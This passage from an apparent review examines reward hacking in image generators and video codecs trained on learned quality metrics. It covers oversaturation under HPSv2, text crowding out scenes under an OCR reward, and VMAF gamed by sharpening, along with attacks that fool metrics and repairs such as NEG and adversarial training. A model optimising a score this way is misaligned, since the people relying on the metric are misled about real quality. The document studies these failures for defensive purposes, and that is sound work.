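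CLIPScore is even more exposed to small image changes. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of images with CLIPScores from 0.366 to 0.369. In Zhang and Wan's test, brightening changed CLIPScore by 0.0074 on average, about two and a half times the range of scores in that group. The comparison is rough because the two papers may use different versions of CLIP.

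Wang, Li and colleagues show that the update divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores. Updates stay bounded as scores converge, because the score differences shrink at the same rate and the squared advantages in any group average exactly 1. But this gives too much weight to a group of near-ties, which counts as much as a group with clear differences.

As in selection, noise matters most when the true differences are small. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each score as a true value plus noise and conclude that normalisation does harm when scores are noisy and tightly clustered. The brightening test gave an estimated noise of 0.55 points. Noise of that size accounts for 88% of the variance in a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

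Li and colleagues tested the effect on language models. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation, one model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. The change had little effect on mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both results fit the noise explanation, though neither involves images.

A consistent bias in a metric can give all of a generator's images the same flaw, because it pushes the weights the same way in every group. Purely random noise would push them in different directions from group to group, which mostly slows learning. If a metric gives a small bonus for saturated colours, for example, that bonus may be the main difference between the scores of images of nearly equal quality. Normalising the scores within each group then gives this small difference as much weight as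 a large one.

### Oversaturated and dark images

Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per group. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the pictures became heavily oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a multimodal model that scores images, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

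Wang, Li and colleagues attribute HPSv2's earlier failure to its more tightly clustered scores. A stronger colour bias would also make it fail sooner, and Yuan and colleagues had separately concluded that HPSv2 favours bright images. Two reward models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A multimodal judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

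$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the judge picks image *i* over image *j*, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the trained models. UniGenBench, which the same paper introduces, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet the requirements in 600 prompts. Gemini agreed with the majority of five people on 83% of 400 such checks.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
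|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from pairwise judgements (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

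PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score all rose when the model was trained with HPSv2 as the reward, even though its pictures became oversaturated. But scores on the two benchmarks that check image content fell.

Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, with the largest gains in lettering (12.69 points) and logical reasoning (12.04 points). Converting UnifiedReward scores to win rates, which changes the form of the reward but keeps the same reward model, added 0.70 points. The other 5.14 came with the switch to a judge that compares images directly, so most of the measured gain probably reflects a better judge.

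Example images show much less darkening after the switch from UnifiedReward scores to win rates. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of win rates, but the method normalises the win rates again, which removes that spread. Four consistently ranked images have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 even if they are nearly tied, and their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the group still gets full weight.

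Win rates do limit how much an image gains from an extreme score. In a group of eight, one image that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65. With win rates from a consistent ranking without ties, the top image's advantage is at most 1.53. An image that exploits the metric to score far above the rest of the group therefore gains no more than one that wins narrowly.

The method also works when some of the comparisons are wrong. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered the UniGenBench result from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result from training on scores. The extra comparisons raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step for groups of 8, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16.

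### Changing the normalisation

Sun and colleagues proved that advantages normalised within each group are biased estimates of the true ones, and that the overestimate is largest where scores vary least. They mention three ways to reduce the problem: discarding prompts whose images all score alike, using a more discriminating reward model, and changing the formula. Their own method, SLAS, takes the last route. It raises the distance from the group's mean to a power above 1:

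$$A_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \Delta r_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

SLAS then divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch of prompts. If the best image is 0.015 above the mean in one group and 0.0015 above it in another, ordinary GRPO gives both images the same advantage, provided the two groups' reward distributions have the same shape. Under SLAS, with γ set to 1 for illustration, the first image's advantage is 100 times as large as the second's.

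The experiments rewarded a mixture of HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores. Training with DanceGRPO raised the small Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score from 0.42 to 0.51 but lowered the much larger FLUX.1-dev's from 0.66 to 0.54. With SLAS, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.53 and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67. Part of FLUX.1-dev's drop under DanceGRPO could come from GenEval's object detector, which may miss objects in heavily stylised pictures. The model's success rate fell from 98% to 88% even on prompts that ask for a single object.

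On long prompts in a newer version of UniGenBench, the SLAS version still scored below the original FLUX.1-dev, at 68.32 compared with 69.22. The DanceGRPO version scored 65.72. Sun and colleagues suggest that the short prompts in the training data caused the remaining loss. Because SLAS changes both the power and the batch-wide scaling, these comparisons don't show how much each contributes.

### Four reward settings, with artefacts under each

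Hong and colleagues looked for failures that different rewards have in common. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps under four settings:

- HPS, a preference model (the paper cites version 2)
- GDino, which uses the object detector Grounding DINO to check for the requested objects
- ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
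- HPS and GDino together

The study tracked eight metrics during training. Training on GDino or ORM raised the model's scores on those rewards but lowered its scores for human preference, aesthetics and technical quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for correct objects and matching content, and the metrics in that run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any setting. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

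The HPS reward produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, while the GDino and ORM rewards produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Images from all four settings included distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies, such as a person with a bear's head.

To test whether metrics penalise such flaws, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same prompt. Human annotators had judged one image in each pair to be free of artefacts and the other to contain them. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

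| Metric | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

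With 202 pairs, guessing would usually score within about seven points of 50%. HPS and DeQA therefore did no better than chance, and the Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse, so some feature of the flawed images must have raised their scores. MANIQA had the smallest average gain under attack in the benchmark by Antsiferova and colleagues, but this robustness evidently doesn't extend to detecting deformed hands.

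GDino, ORM and UnifiedReward failed differently, by giving most or many pairs equal scores. When their scores did differ, they were right 74% to 78% of the time. Training on such a reward mainly fails to push a generator away from artefacts, rather than pushing it towards them.

The last row is Hong and colleagues' own reward. ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal model, whether an image contains artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

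$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{P(\text{"no"})}{P(\text{"yes"}) + P(\text{"no"})}$$

The model's weights stay fixed. An automatic procedure rewrites the question after looking at images the model got wrong, and keeps the versions that best separate clean from flawed images. The procedure used about 200 labelled samples, and the paper doesn't state that the 202 test pairs were separate from them, so the 80% figure may be too optimistic for new images.

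Training provides a better test. The next table gives results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates each image. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%. Each cell shows the score, multiplied by 100, before and after Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the training reward.

| Training reward | Realism, 1-billion model | Overall, 1-billion model | Realism, 7-billion model | Overall, 7-billion model |
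|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 27.8 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| HPS | 45.2 → 57.6 | 35.9 → 38.0 | 47.5 → 66.1 | 45.1 → 48.8 |
| GDino | 41.0 → 55.5 | 32.9 → 38.2 | 51.7 → 63.0 | 46.9 → 49.4 |
| ORM | 47.5 → 56.0 | 37.0 → 39.6 | 58.0 → 63.6 | 48.5 → 51.2 |
| HPS and GDino | 48.1 → 57.7 | 37.9 → 40.1 | 57.0 → 64.7 | 51.6 → 52.3 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism by 5.6 to 18.6 points in every setting. Overall scores rose less, by 0.6 to 5.3 points, and aesthetic ratings often fell. With HPS on the smaller model, for instance, the aesthetic rating dropped from 61.2 to 54.7 as the colours became less vivid. People would have to confirm the gains in realism, because *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* found that GPT-4o was often no better than guessing at detecting rendering flaws.

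The rows without ArtifactReward also complicate the claim that training caused the artefacts. According to GPT-4o, every reward made the smaller model's images more realistic than before training. On the larger model, HPS and GDino lowered realism, while ORM and the combined reward raised it. In Hong and colleagues' own curves, the ArtifactReward score did not rise meaningfully during training on the existing rewards. That fits a model that had artefacts from the start and never learned to avoid them. The oversaturation under HPS is better evidence of reward hacking, because HPS clearly encouraged it.

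ArtifactReward is the same kind of score as VQAScore, and optimised image changes could raise VQAScore when it was computed with a Qwen2.5-VL model. A generator trained hard enough on ArtifactReward might learn to exploit it too.

### Bigger letters and stray ornaments

Wang, Chen and colleagues studied a reward that measures how accurately a text-recognition (OCR) program can read the text in an image. In one example, a picture contained the right words at a slant and received only half the full score, although people could read them. A generator can avoid this penalty by making letters larger and straighter. FLUX.1-dev, trained on this reward with Flow-GRPO, did so until the words crowded out the rest of the scene. For instance, a map with a caption became a giant banner without the map.

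To take such damage into account, they calculate a corrected score from the reward *r* and *û*, the average of UnifiedReward's ratings for prompt match, coherence and style on a scale of 1 to 5:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$$

GDRO is a training method that learns from a fixed collection of scored images instead of generating new ones at every step. In the paper that introduced it, 21 people also picked the best image from each of 20 sets.

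| Model | OCR reward | Average UnifiedReward rating | Corrected score | Votes for best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 3.43 | 0.45 | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 3.40 | 0.55 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 3.29 | 0.48 | 8.1% |
| GDRO, step 300 | 0.87 | 3.42 | 0.57 | 33.8% |

Between steps 160 and 400, Flow-GRPO's reward rose by eight points out of 100, while its share of the quality votes fell by more than half. When people judged only the accuracy of the text, they rated the trained models as tied in 83% of cases. The later rise in reward therefore brought little improvement that people could see. GDRO matched Flow-GRPO's step-160 reward in about half the computing time, and its quality votes stayed level with the original model's.

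The corrected score is weaker evidence than the votes. Because its formula subtracts a constant of 3, a small drop in UnifiedReward lowers the score a lot. If the formula subtracted 1 instead (the bottom of the rating scale), step 400 would score higher than step 160. UnifiedReward also has flaws, as the dark images in the Pref-GRPO experiments show. For a second task, based on GenEval, the formula leaves out the rating for prompt match because that rating rose as the pictures lost detail. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't measure the degree of hacking precisely.

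A more accurate reward model might reduce this exploitation. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trained a preference model on 1.5 million comparisons, some of which included real photographs. On the paper's own test set, the model predicted people's choices 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2. Ma and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations with each model as the reward. They report that training with HPSv2 produced meaningless accessories, spots of light and objects nobody had asked for, and that training with HPSv3 did so much less.

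The evidence consists of example images, with no count of how often such additions appeared. A short run also doesn't show whether a reward resists exploitation or just takes longer to exploit.

### Broad bias or local sensitivity

Most of the failures in these experiments are easy to see: garish or dark colours, huge letters, stray ornaments and deformed bodies. They suggest that the metric rewards a visible feature more than people do (a broad bias) or doesn't penalise a visible flaw (a blind spot). Local sensitivity is a different fault, in which the score changes after an edit that people can't see. A metric can have one fault without the other. For example, a formula that measured average saturation would barely react to a one-level change, but training on it would ruin the colours.

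Group normalisation links the two faults because it magnifies any small score difference, whatever the cause. Universal perturbations show that the faults can also overlap. If one faint pattern raises a metric's score on almost every image, a generator could learn to add it as easily as it could learn to favour bright colours. A very strong version of the pattern would be visible, and researchers would describe it as an artefact.

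None of the results above show that an invisible pattern contributed to the rise in reward, but the visible damage doesn't rule it out, since a dark picture can also carry a faint texture. Researchers usually discover reward hacking by looking at pictures, so they would probably miss a generator that had learned only to add an invisible pattern. Its reward would rise while its images looked normal, and researchers would mistake this for a modest improvement.

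Agreement among metrics is only weak evidence. The model trained on HPSv2 also gained on PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score, as expected if all four give vivid colours higher scores. But PickScore, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score all build on CLIP, so a pattern that exploits one could also raise scores on the others.

Rescoring the images after a mild alteration would be a more direct test. An experimenter would generate images from the same prompts and starting noise before and after training, then apply the same alteration *T* to both sets. *T* could be a slight blur or re-encoding as a high-quality JPEG. The share of the gain in reward that survives is

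$$S = \frac{\bar{R}(T(x_{\text{after}})) - \bar{R}(T(x_{\text{before}}))}{\bar{R}(x_{\text{after}}) - \bar{R}(x_{\text{before}})}$$

Suppose training raises the average reward from 0.280 to 0.340. If blurring the images changes these averages to 0.276 and 0.333, 95% of the gain remains, and the cause is probably something coarse, such as colour or the size of letters. If blurring changes them to 0.276 and 0.288, only 20% remains, and most of the gain depended on fine detail. The formula uses images from both before and after training because blur can lower the scores of ordinary pictures too.

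A low share doesn't prove an invisible trick, because the generator may have learned to draw real hair or fabric that the blur removes. Proof would require people to compare the images with and without the alteration and fail to tell them apart. Testing several kinds of alteration would also be better than testing one, since a pattern that blur removes may survive JPEG compression, or the reverse.

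A high share is also inconclusive, because uniform brightening by one level passes through a blur unchanged, although nobody can see it. To check for such shifts, the experimenter could match the average brightness and saturation of the later images to those of the earlier ones, then score them again. If the gain disappears, it came from colour, and the size of the adjustment shows whether people could have noticed the shift.

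## A case from industry: video compression scores

The best-documented exploitation of a learned metric outside the laboratory comes from video compression. Encoders shrink videos for streaming, and developers compare them by the bitrate (data per second) each needs to reach a given quality score. That score is often VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion), which Netflix developed and open-sourced. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it a de facto standard for the video industry. Anything that raises VMAF at a fixed bitrate also lowers the bitrate needed to reach a given VMAF score, so developers have a commercial reason to look for tricks that raise it.

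### Why sharpening raises the score

VMAF is a learned metric but not a neural network. It compares each frame with the original using a few hand-designed measures, then combines the results using support vector regression, a statistical method that Netflix fitted to viewers' ratings. In a Netflix memo, *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, Li (2020) traces the effect of sharpening to two of these measures.

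Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's information a viewer can still get from the altered frame. It treats each small area of that frame as the original detail multiplied by a gain *g*, plus some noise:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{g_i^2\,\sigma_{C,i}^2}{\sigma_{V,i}^2 + \sigma_N^2}\right)}{\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma_{C,i}^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}$$

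Here σ²_C is the variance of the original detail in area *i*, σ²_V is the variance of the added noise, and σ²_N is a constant for noise in human vision. An exact copy has a gain and a VIF of 1. Compression blurs detail, which lowers the gain below 1. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 raises the gain to 1.5 without adding noise, so VIF exceeds 1. For example, if the detail in an area has 100 times the variance of the visual noise, the ratio for that area is 1.17.

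The detail loss metric (DLM) compares the strength of edges and textures. It normally caps surviving detail at its original strength, except in cases of contrast enhancement. If the balance between horizontal and vertical detail at a point has hardly changed, DLM counts the extra strength in full, so it can also exceed 1.

Both measures therefore let an altered frame score higher than the original, as their designers intended. But VMAF keeps rising even when someone sharpens a frame too much. Netflix designed VMAF for films and series damaged by compression and resizing. Such damage rarely pushes either measure above 1, so the regression probably had few ratings in that range to fit.

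### An encoder with a VMAF setting

AV1 is a video format from the Alliance for Open Media (AOMedia), an industry group, and libaom is the group's own encoder. By July 2020, Google had added a setting to libaom called *tune=vmaf*, which sharpens frames before compressing them. For a colour value *x* and sharpening strength *a*, the filter computes

$$x' = x + a\,\big(x - \text{blur}(x)\big)$$

In the source code from AOMedia (2019), libaom chooses *a* by starting from the strength it used for an earlier frame and changing it in steps of 0.05, for up to 20 steps, as long as an estimate based on VMAF keeps rising. The estimate reduces the gain when sharpening makes the frame busier, presumably because busy frames need more data. The search optimises only one number per frame, whereas the attacks on image metrics adjusted every colour value separately.

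*Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 paper by Deng, Han and Xu in which sharpening cut the bitrate by 37.91% at equal VMAF, while better encoding decisions alone cut it by 4.69%. The sharpened video starts with a higher score, so the encoder can discard more data before the score falls back to its old level. Viewers get a sharper but more heavily compressed picture, and equal VMAF scores don't show that it looks equally good.

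Google was open about this, and Li writes of the work with respect. Sharpening becomes a problem when someone uses VMAF to compare compression methods, because it is not compression and any competitor could add it. Li notes that outsiders can't easily separate sharpening from compression, especially in proprietary encoders.

The practice continued in 2026, when the SVT-AV1 project, which develops another AV1 encoder, merged a similar setting, according to StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation*. *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode*, by Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner, describes the setting. It sharpens every frame to raise VMAF but saves time by never computing VMAF during encoding. It sharpens noisy frames less and limits the change at strong edges.

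### Netflix's "no enhancement gain" version

Netflix responded in July 2020 with a version of VMAF called NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It caps each gain *g* in the VIF formula at 1 and stops DLM from counting detail beyond its original strength. Users can set a higher limit to allow some enhancement.

Li tested both versions on the first frame of a standard test video. The table includes two uncompressed edits and two frames that libaom compressed at the same quality setting. Histogram equalisation spreads brightness values more evenly, which usually increases contrast. VMAF software normally caps scores at 100, but Li disabled the cap.

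| Frame | Standard VMAF | NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom, *tune=vmaf* | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The tuned frame scores 9.7 points higher than the other compressed frame on standard VMAF but 5.7 points lower on NEG. NEG also penalizes strong sharpening rather than just ignoring it, since the sharpened frame scores 12.1 points below the original.

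Li found that NEG agreed with viewers' ratings as well as standard VMAF did on two collections of compressed videos, though its scores were typically 1 to 3 points lower. Netflix recommends NEG for comparing codecs (methods of encoding and decoding video) and standard VMAF for judging compression and enhancement together. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model* similarly suggests standard VMAF for everyday encoding decisions and NEG for evaluating codecs or preprocessing.

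Sharpening can still raise the NEG score somewhat, because compression typically pushes the gain below 1 and the cap only limits gains above 1. If compression leaves a gain of 0.8, strengthening the detail by 25% brings it back to 1, and the score rises as long as the sharpening adds little noise.

A later libaom setting takes advantage of this. AOMedia's *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode* describes a search that sharpens a compressed frame in small steps until its NEG score against the original stops rising, then applies that sharpening strength to the next frame before compressing it. Across four groups of test videos, the setting lowered the bitrate by 6.1% to 8.2% at equal NEG and by 16.7% to 21.0% at equal standard VMAF. It raised the bitrate by 11.0% to 12.8% at equal PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, a decibel measure based on the average squared pixel difference, where higher is better). The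 setting also changes how libaom distributes data within and between frames, so sharpening accounts for only part of these differences.

### Higher scores and viewers' choices

Siniukov and colleagues tested how much ordinary filters could raise the scores from both versions. They collected 618 full-HD videos and tuned each filter on the first ten frames using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings found so far. The most effective filter was CLAHE, a form of histogram equalisation that works on small regions and limits the increase in contrast. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%.

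Uncompressed videos score close to 100 against themselves, so the largest gains imply scores of around 300, which software with the usual cut-off would display as 100. The gains still matter in practice because compressed videos start lower and have room to rise. When Siniukov and colleagues compressed several of the filtered videos at five bitrates, the gains stayed about the same as before compression and were generally larger at high bitrates.

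In tests of NEG on 22 compressed videos, the best method combined sharpening with gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the middle tones. It raised the NEG score by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%.

They then showed 114 people pairs of versions of six videos and collected 1,584 choices. Each video came in its original form and in five filtered versions, made with settings that had raised VMAF by 46% on average. When the original was paired with a filtered version, people chose the original 58.3% of the time. Siniukov and colleagues conclude that the two were mostly indistinguishable, but an average near 50% can also arise when people like some filters and dislike others. If the choices were spread evenly over all pairs of versions, about 528 involved the original, so 58.3% is too high to be chance. The combination that worked best against NEG looked worst to viewers.

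### Codecs trained on NEG

Developers can train a neural codec directly on a metric, adjusting millions of weights rather than the few settings of a filter. This requires gradients, which Netflix's own VMAF software doesn't supply. In *VMAF Re-implementation on PyTorch*, Aistov and Koroteev (2023) rewrote VMAF to supply them and matched the original's scores to within about 0.01 points. They used this version to train a preprocessing filter that outperformed ordinary sharpening.

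In February 2026, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues used that software to fine-tune three neural image codecs on NEG (*On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*). They trained either the encoder or the decoder and left the other unchanged. The table gives PSNR and NEG scores on a standard set of photographs, at nearly equal bitrates.

| Codec | Before fine-tuning | Encoder tuned on NEG | Decoder tuned on NEG |
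|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | 31.55 dB, NEG 79.78 | 29.22 dB, NEG 82.83 | 13.86 dB, NEG 85.10 |
| Mbt2018 | 31.68 dB, NEG 78.75 | 29.94 dB, NEG 82.48 | 20.91 dB, NEG 82.03 |
| TCM | 35.20 dB, NEG 87.23 | 31.91 dB, NEG 89.37 | 13.61 dB, NEG 89.88 |

With the tuned Cheng2020 decoder, NEG rose by 5.3 points while the typical error in a colour value grew from roughly 7 levels to roughly 52. Horizontal lines covered the pictures, and ripples appeared along edges. The other two decoders added a fine checkerboard pattern. NEG caps how much extra detail counts in the score, but evidently it doesn't penalise every kind of false detail.

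Tuning the encoders did less harm, probably because the unchanged decoders limited which pictures could be produced. Most of the damage came from the decoders' last layers. Training just the final block of Cheng2020's decoder, which has about 14,000 weights, cut PSNR by 8 dB in a single pass through the training data.

As a remedy, Fingscheidt and colleagues mix NEG with two measures that penalise such patterns:

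$$\mathcal{L} = R + \lambda\Big[\alpha\,\text{MSE} + \beta\beta'(1-\text{MS-SSIM}) + \gamma\gamma'(100-\text{NEG})\Big]$$

*R* is the bitrate, MSE is the mean squared pixel difference and MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that works at several scales. The constants β′ and γ′ bring the three measures into a similar range, so α, β and γ, which add up to 1, set the share of each. λ sets the balance between quality and bitrate.

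The best mix for encoders was 20% MSE, 40% MS-SSIM and 40% NEG. For Cheng2020, this mix kept 1.87 of the 3.05 points that training on NEG alone had added, and reduced the drop in PSNR from 2.33 dB to 0.45 dB. For decoders, the recommended mix was 80% MSE, 10% MS-SSIM and 10% NEG.

The decoder recommendation depends heavily on one surprising result. Cheng2020 scored 82.22 with 10% of the weight on NEG, higher than with 20%, 30%, 40% or 80%. Neither of the other codecs shows this pattern. If the score were 80.22, the recommended mix would tie with two others in the paper's ranking. The ranking uses only PSNR, MS-SSIM and NEG itself. Fingscheidt and colleagues inspected sample pictures and thought the recommended encoder mix looked best, but saw no clear winner among the decoder mixes. They did not run a study with viewers.

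### VMAF v1

Netflix announced v1, a new generation of models, in its *VMAF* repository in June 2026. Bampis and colleagues write that the old version tended to favour higher resolutions at low bitrates, even when the compression damage was annoying. One reason was that DLM measures lost detail but is less sensitive to additions such as visible blocks. VMAF v1 therefore also measures these additions.

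NEG is now on by default, according to *VMAF v1*, thenote.app's summary of Netflix's announcement. The summary's stated reason is to preserve creative intent, meaning that an encoder shouldn't alter the look a film's makers chose. Fora Soft, a video software company, also reports the new default.

The new measure of additions might penalise the lines and checkerboards from the fine-tuned decoders, but Fingscheidt and colleagues used the older NEG, so their experiments don't show whether it would. The change of default also makes it more important to name the version with every score, because the same sharpened video could score high under the old default and low under the new one.

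### When a higher score is deserved

Li acknowledges that sharpening and added contrast can improve a picture. In the study by Siniukov and colleagues, the version that viewers rated highest used tone mapping, which adjusts the range of brightness. That version also had a higher VMAF score than the original for all six videos, by between 16% and 107%. Standard VMAF correctly scored these versions above the originals, although the study doesn't show that the size of the increase was justified.

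It is unclear whether NEG predicts viewers' opinions less well than standard VMAF. *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons* (2021), a study with several hundred viewers, found that NEG correlated less with visual quality, but Li found no difference. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Don’t Mislead* reports correlations of around 0.9 for both versions on neural video codecs. The answer may depend on how many of the test videos contain enhancement that viewers like.

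The two versions also suit different purposes. A service that wants to know which stream its customers will enjoy more can reasonably count a pleasing increase in contrast as an improvement, while an engineer comparing two codecs or a director checking a finished film can reasonably treat it as an error.

### How far the case carries over

These edits are much larger than a one-level change. Changing every value by one level gives a PSNR of 48.1 dB. In one of Li's examples, a frame with added contrast had a PSNR of 24.4 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 15 levels. Standard VMAF gave the frame 100, the highest score it can display, and NEG gave it 88.0.

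Brightening every pixel by one level should also barely change the older VMAF's score. VIF depends on how brightness varies within each area, and DLM on differences between neighbouring pixels, so adding the same amount to every pixel changes neither, except where values are already at the maximum. VMAF's weakness is therefore a broad bias towards strong detail, like the colour biases that image generators exploited during training, rather than the local sensitivity that Zhang and Wan found in alignment metrics.

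The same kind of preprocessing does work against learned image metrics. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained networks, each aimed at one metric, to alter photographs before JPEG compression. Each network had only 32,707 weights and worked on any photograph. They also asked 531 people to choose between compressed images with and without this preprocessing.

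| Target metric | Metric scored the preprocessed image higher | People chose the preprocessed image |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |

LPIPS and DISTS are learned, while HaarPSI and VIF are hand-designed formulas, so this weakness isn't specific to neural networks. The study used few image pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but people clearly disagreed with all four metrics.

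Checking other metrics often exposed the manipulation. PSNR and SSIM worked best for this because they usually fell when the target metric rose, much as PSNR fell sharply for the decoders trained on NEG. DISTS did not reveal the preprocessing aimed at LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar structures. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin warn that a network trained to raise all the metrics at once, with barely visible changes, could escape this check.

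## Tests of repairs

Some repairs address a single known weakness. NEG limits the credit for sharpening, blur filters make LPIPS steadier under shifts, calibrated scoring lowers unstable scores, and pairwise rewards and ArtifactReward change what a generator learns from. Other researchers have tried to make metrics steady under any small change, including one found by optimisation. These repairs usually reduce agreement with human judgments somewhat, and several failed against attacks designed to account for them.

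### Retraining the feature network

Adversarial training is the main practical defence for classifiers. At every step, a search looks for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error. The network then learns from the altered image, with the original label:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\kappa}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

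Here θ stands for the network's weights, 𝓛 for its error and κ for the limit on the Euclidean length of the change.

Alfarra and colleagues proposed R-FID, which keeps the FID formula but takes its features from an Inception network trained in this way. They repeated their attack on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels. The attack had raised FID to 7,929, but it raised R-FID only to 21.0 with κ at 64 and to 4.5 with κ at 128.

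The two scores have different scales, so these figures exaggerate the gain. StyleGAN2's faces have an FID of 2.65 against real faces, but an R-FID of 113.8 (with κ at 128). A fairer test is to compare the R-FID the attack produces with the R-FID that visible damage produces. The mildest blur that Alfarra and colleagues tried gave an R-FID of 15.5, above the attack's 4.5. But when they raised the attack's budget to 0.03, about 7.7 levels, it reached 264.6, more than their heaviest blur (89.1) or their heaviest noise (198.3). They did not compare R-FID with human ratings, so it is unknown how well it agrees with them compared with FID.

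Adversarial training can also improve a similarity metric's agreement with people. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP so that its embedding of an attacked image stays close to the original network's embedding of the unaltered image. For one version of CLIP, agreement with people rose from 85.1% to 91.1% of comparisons. When a search could alter the reference by up to 4 levels, agreement rose from 0.0% to 71.8%. On BAPPS, which contains small distorted patches, agreement rose from 69.1% to 74.1% without an attack but reached only 20.3% under attack.

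This training needs no human ratings. It also keeps the image embedding compatible with CLIP's text network, so the trained model could replace CLIP in CLIPScore, although better agreement on image similarity doesn't guarantee better scores for prompts.

### Why the right label is unclear

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after an attack, so a classifier can be trained on it with the old label. For a quality metric, the old rating may no longer be right, because the added noise may itself make the picture worse. Suppose people rated a photograph 70 out of 100 and would rate the noisy copy 66. If the metric is trained to return 70 for the copy, it learns to ignore real noise. Training it to return 50 would make it lower scores too much for changes that people hardly see. People can't rate all the altered images, because training creates new ones at every step.

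Chistyakova, Antsiferova and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training*, lower the label according to how much another metric thinks the image has changed. With SSIM, the new label is

$$y' = y - (1-\text{SSIM})\,y$$

Multiplying a label of 70 by an SSIM of 0.95 gives a corrected label of 66.5. The quality of the correction is limited by that of SSIM, which agrees with human judgments less well than the learned metrics do.

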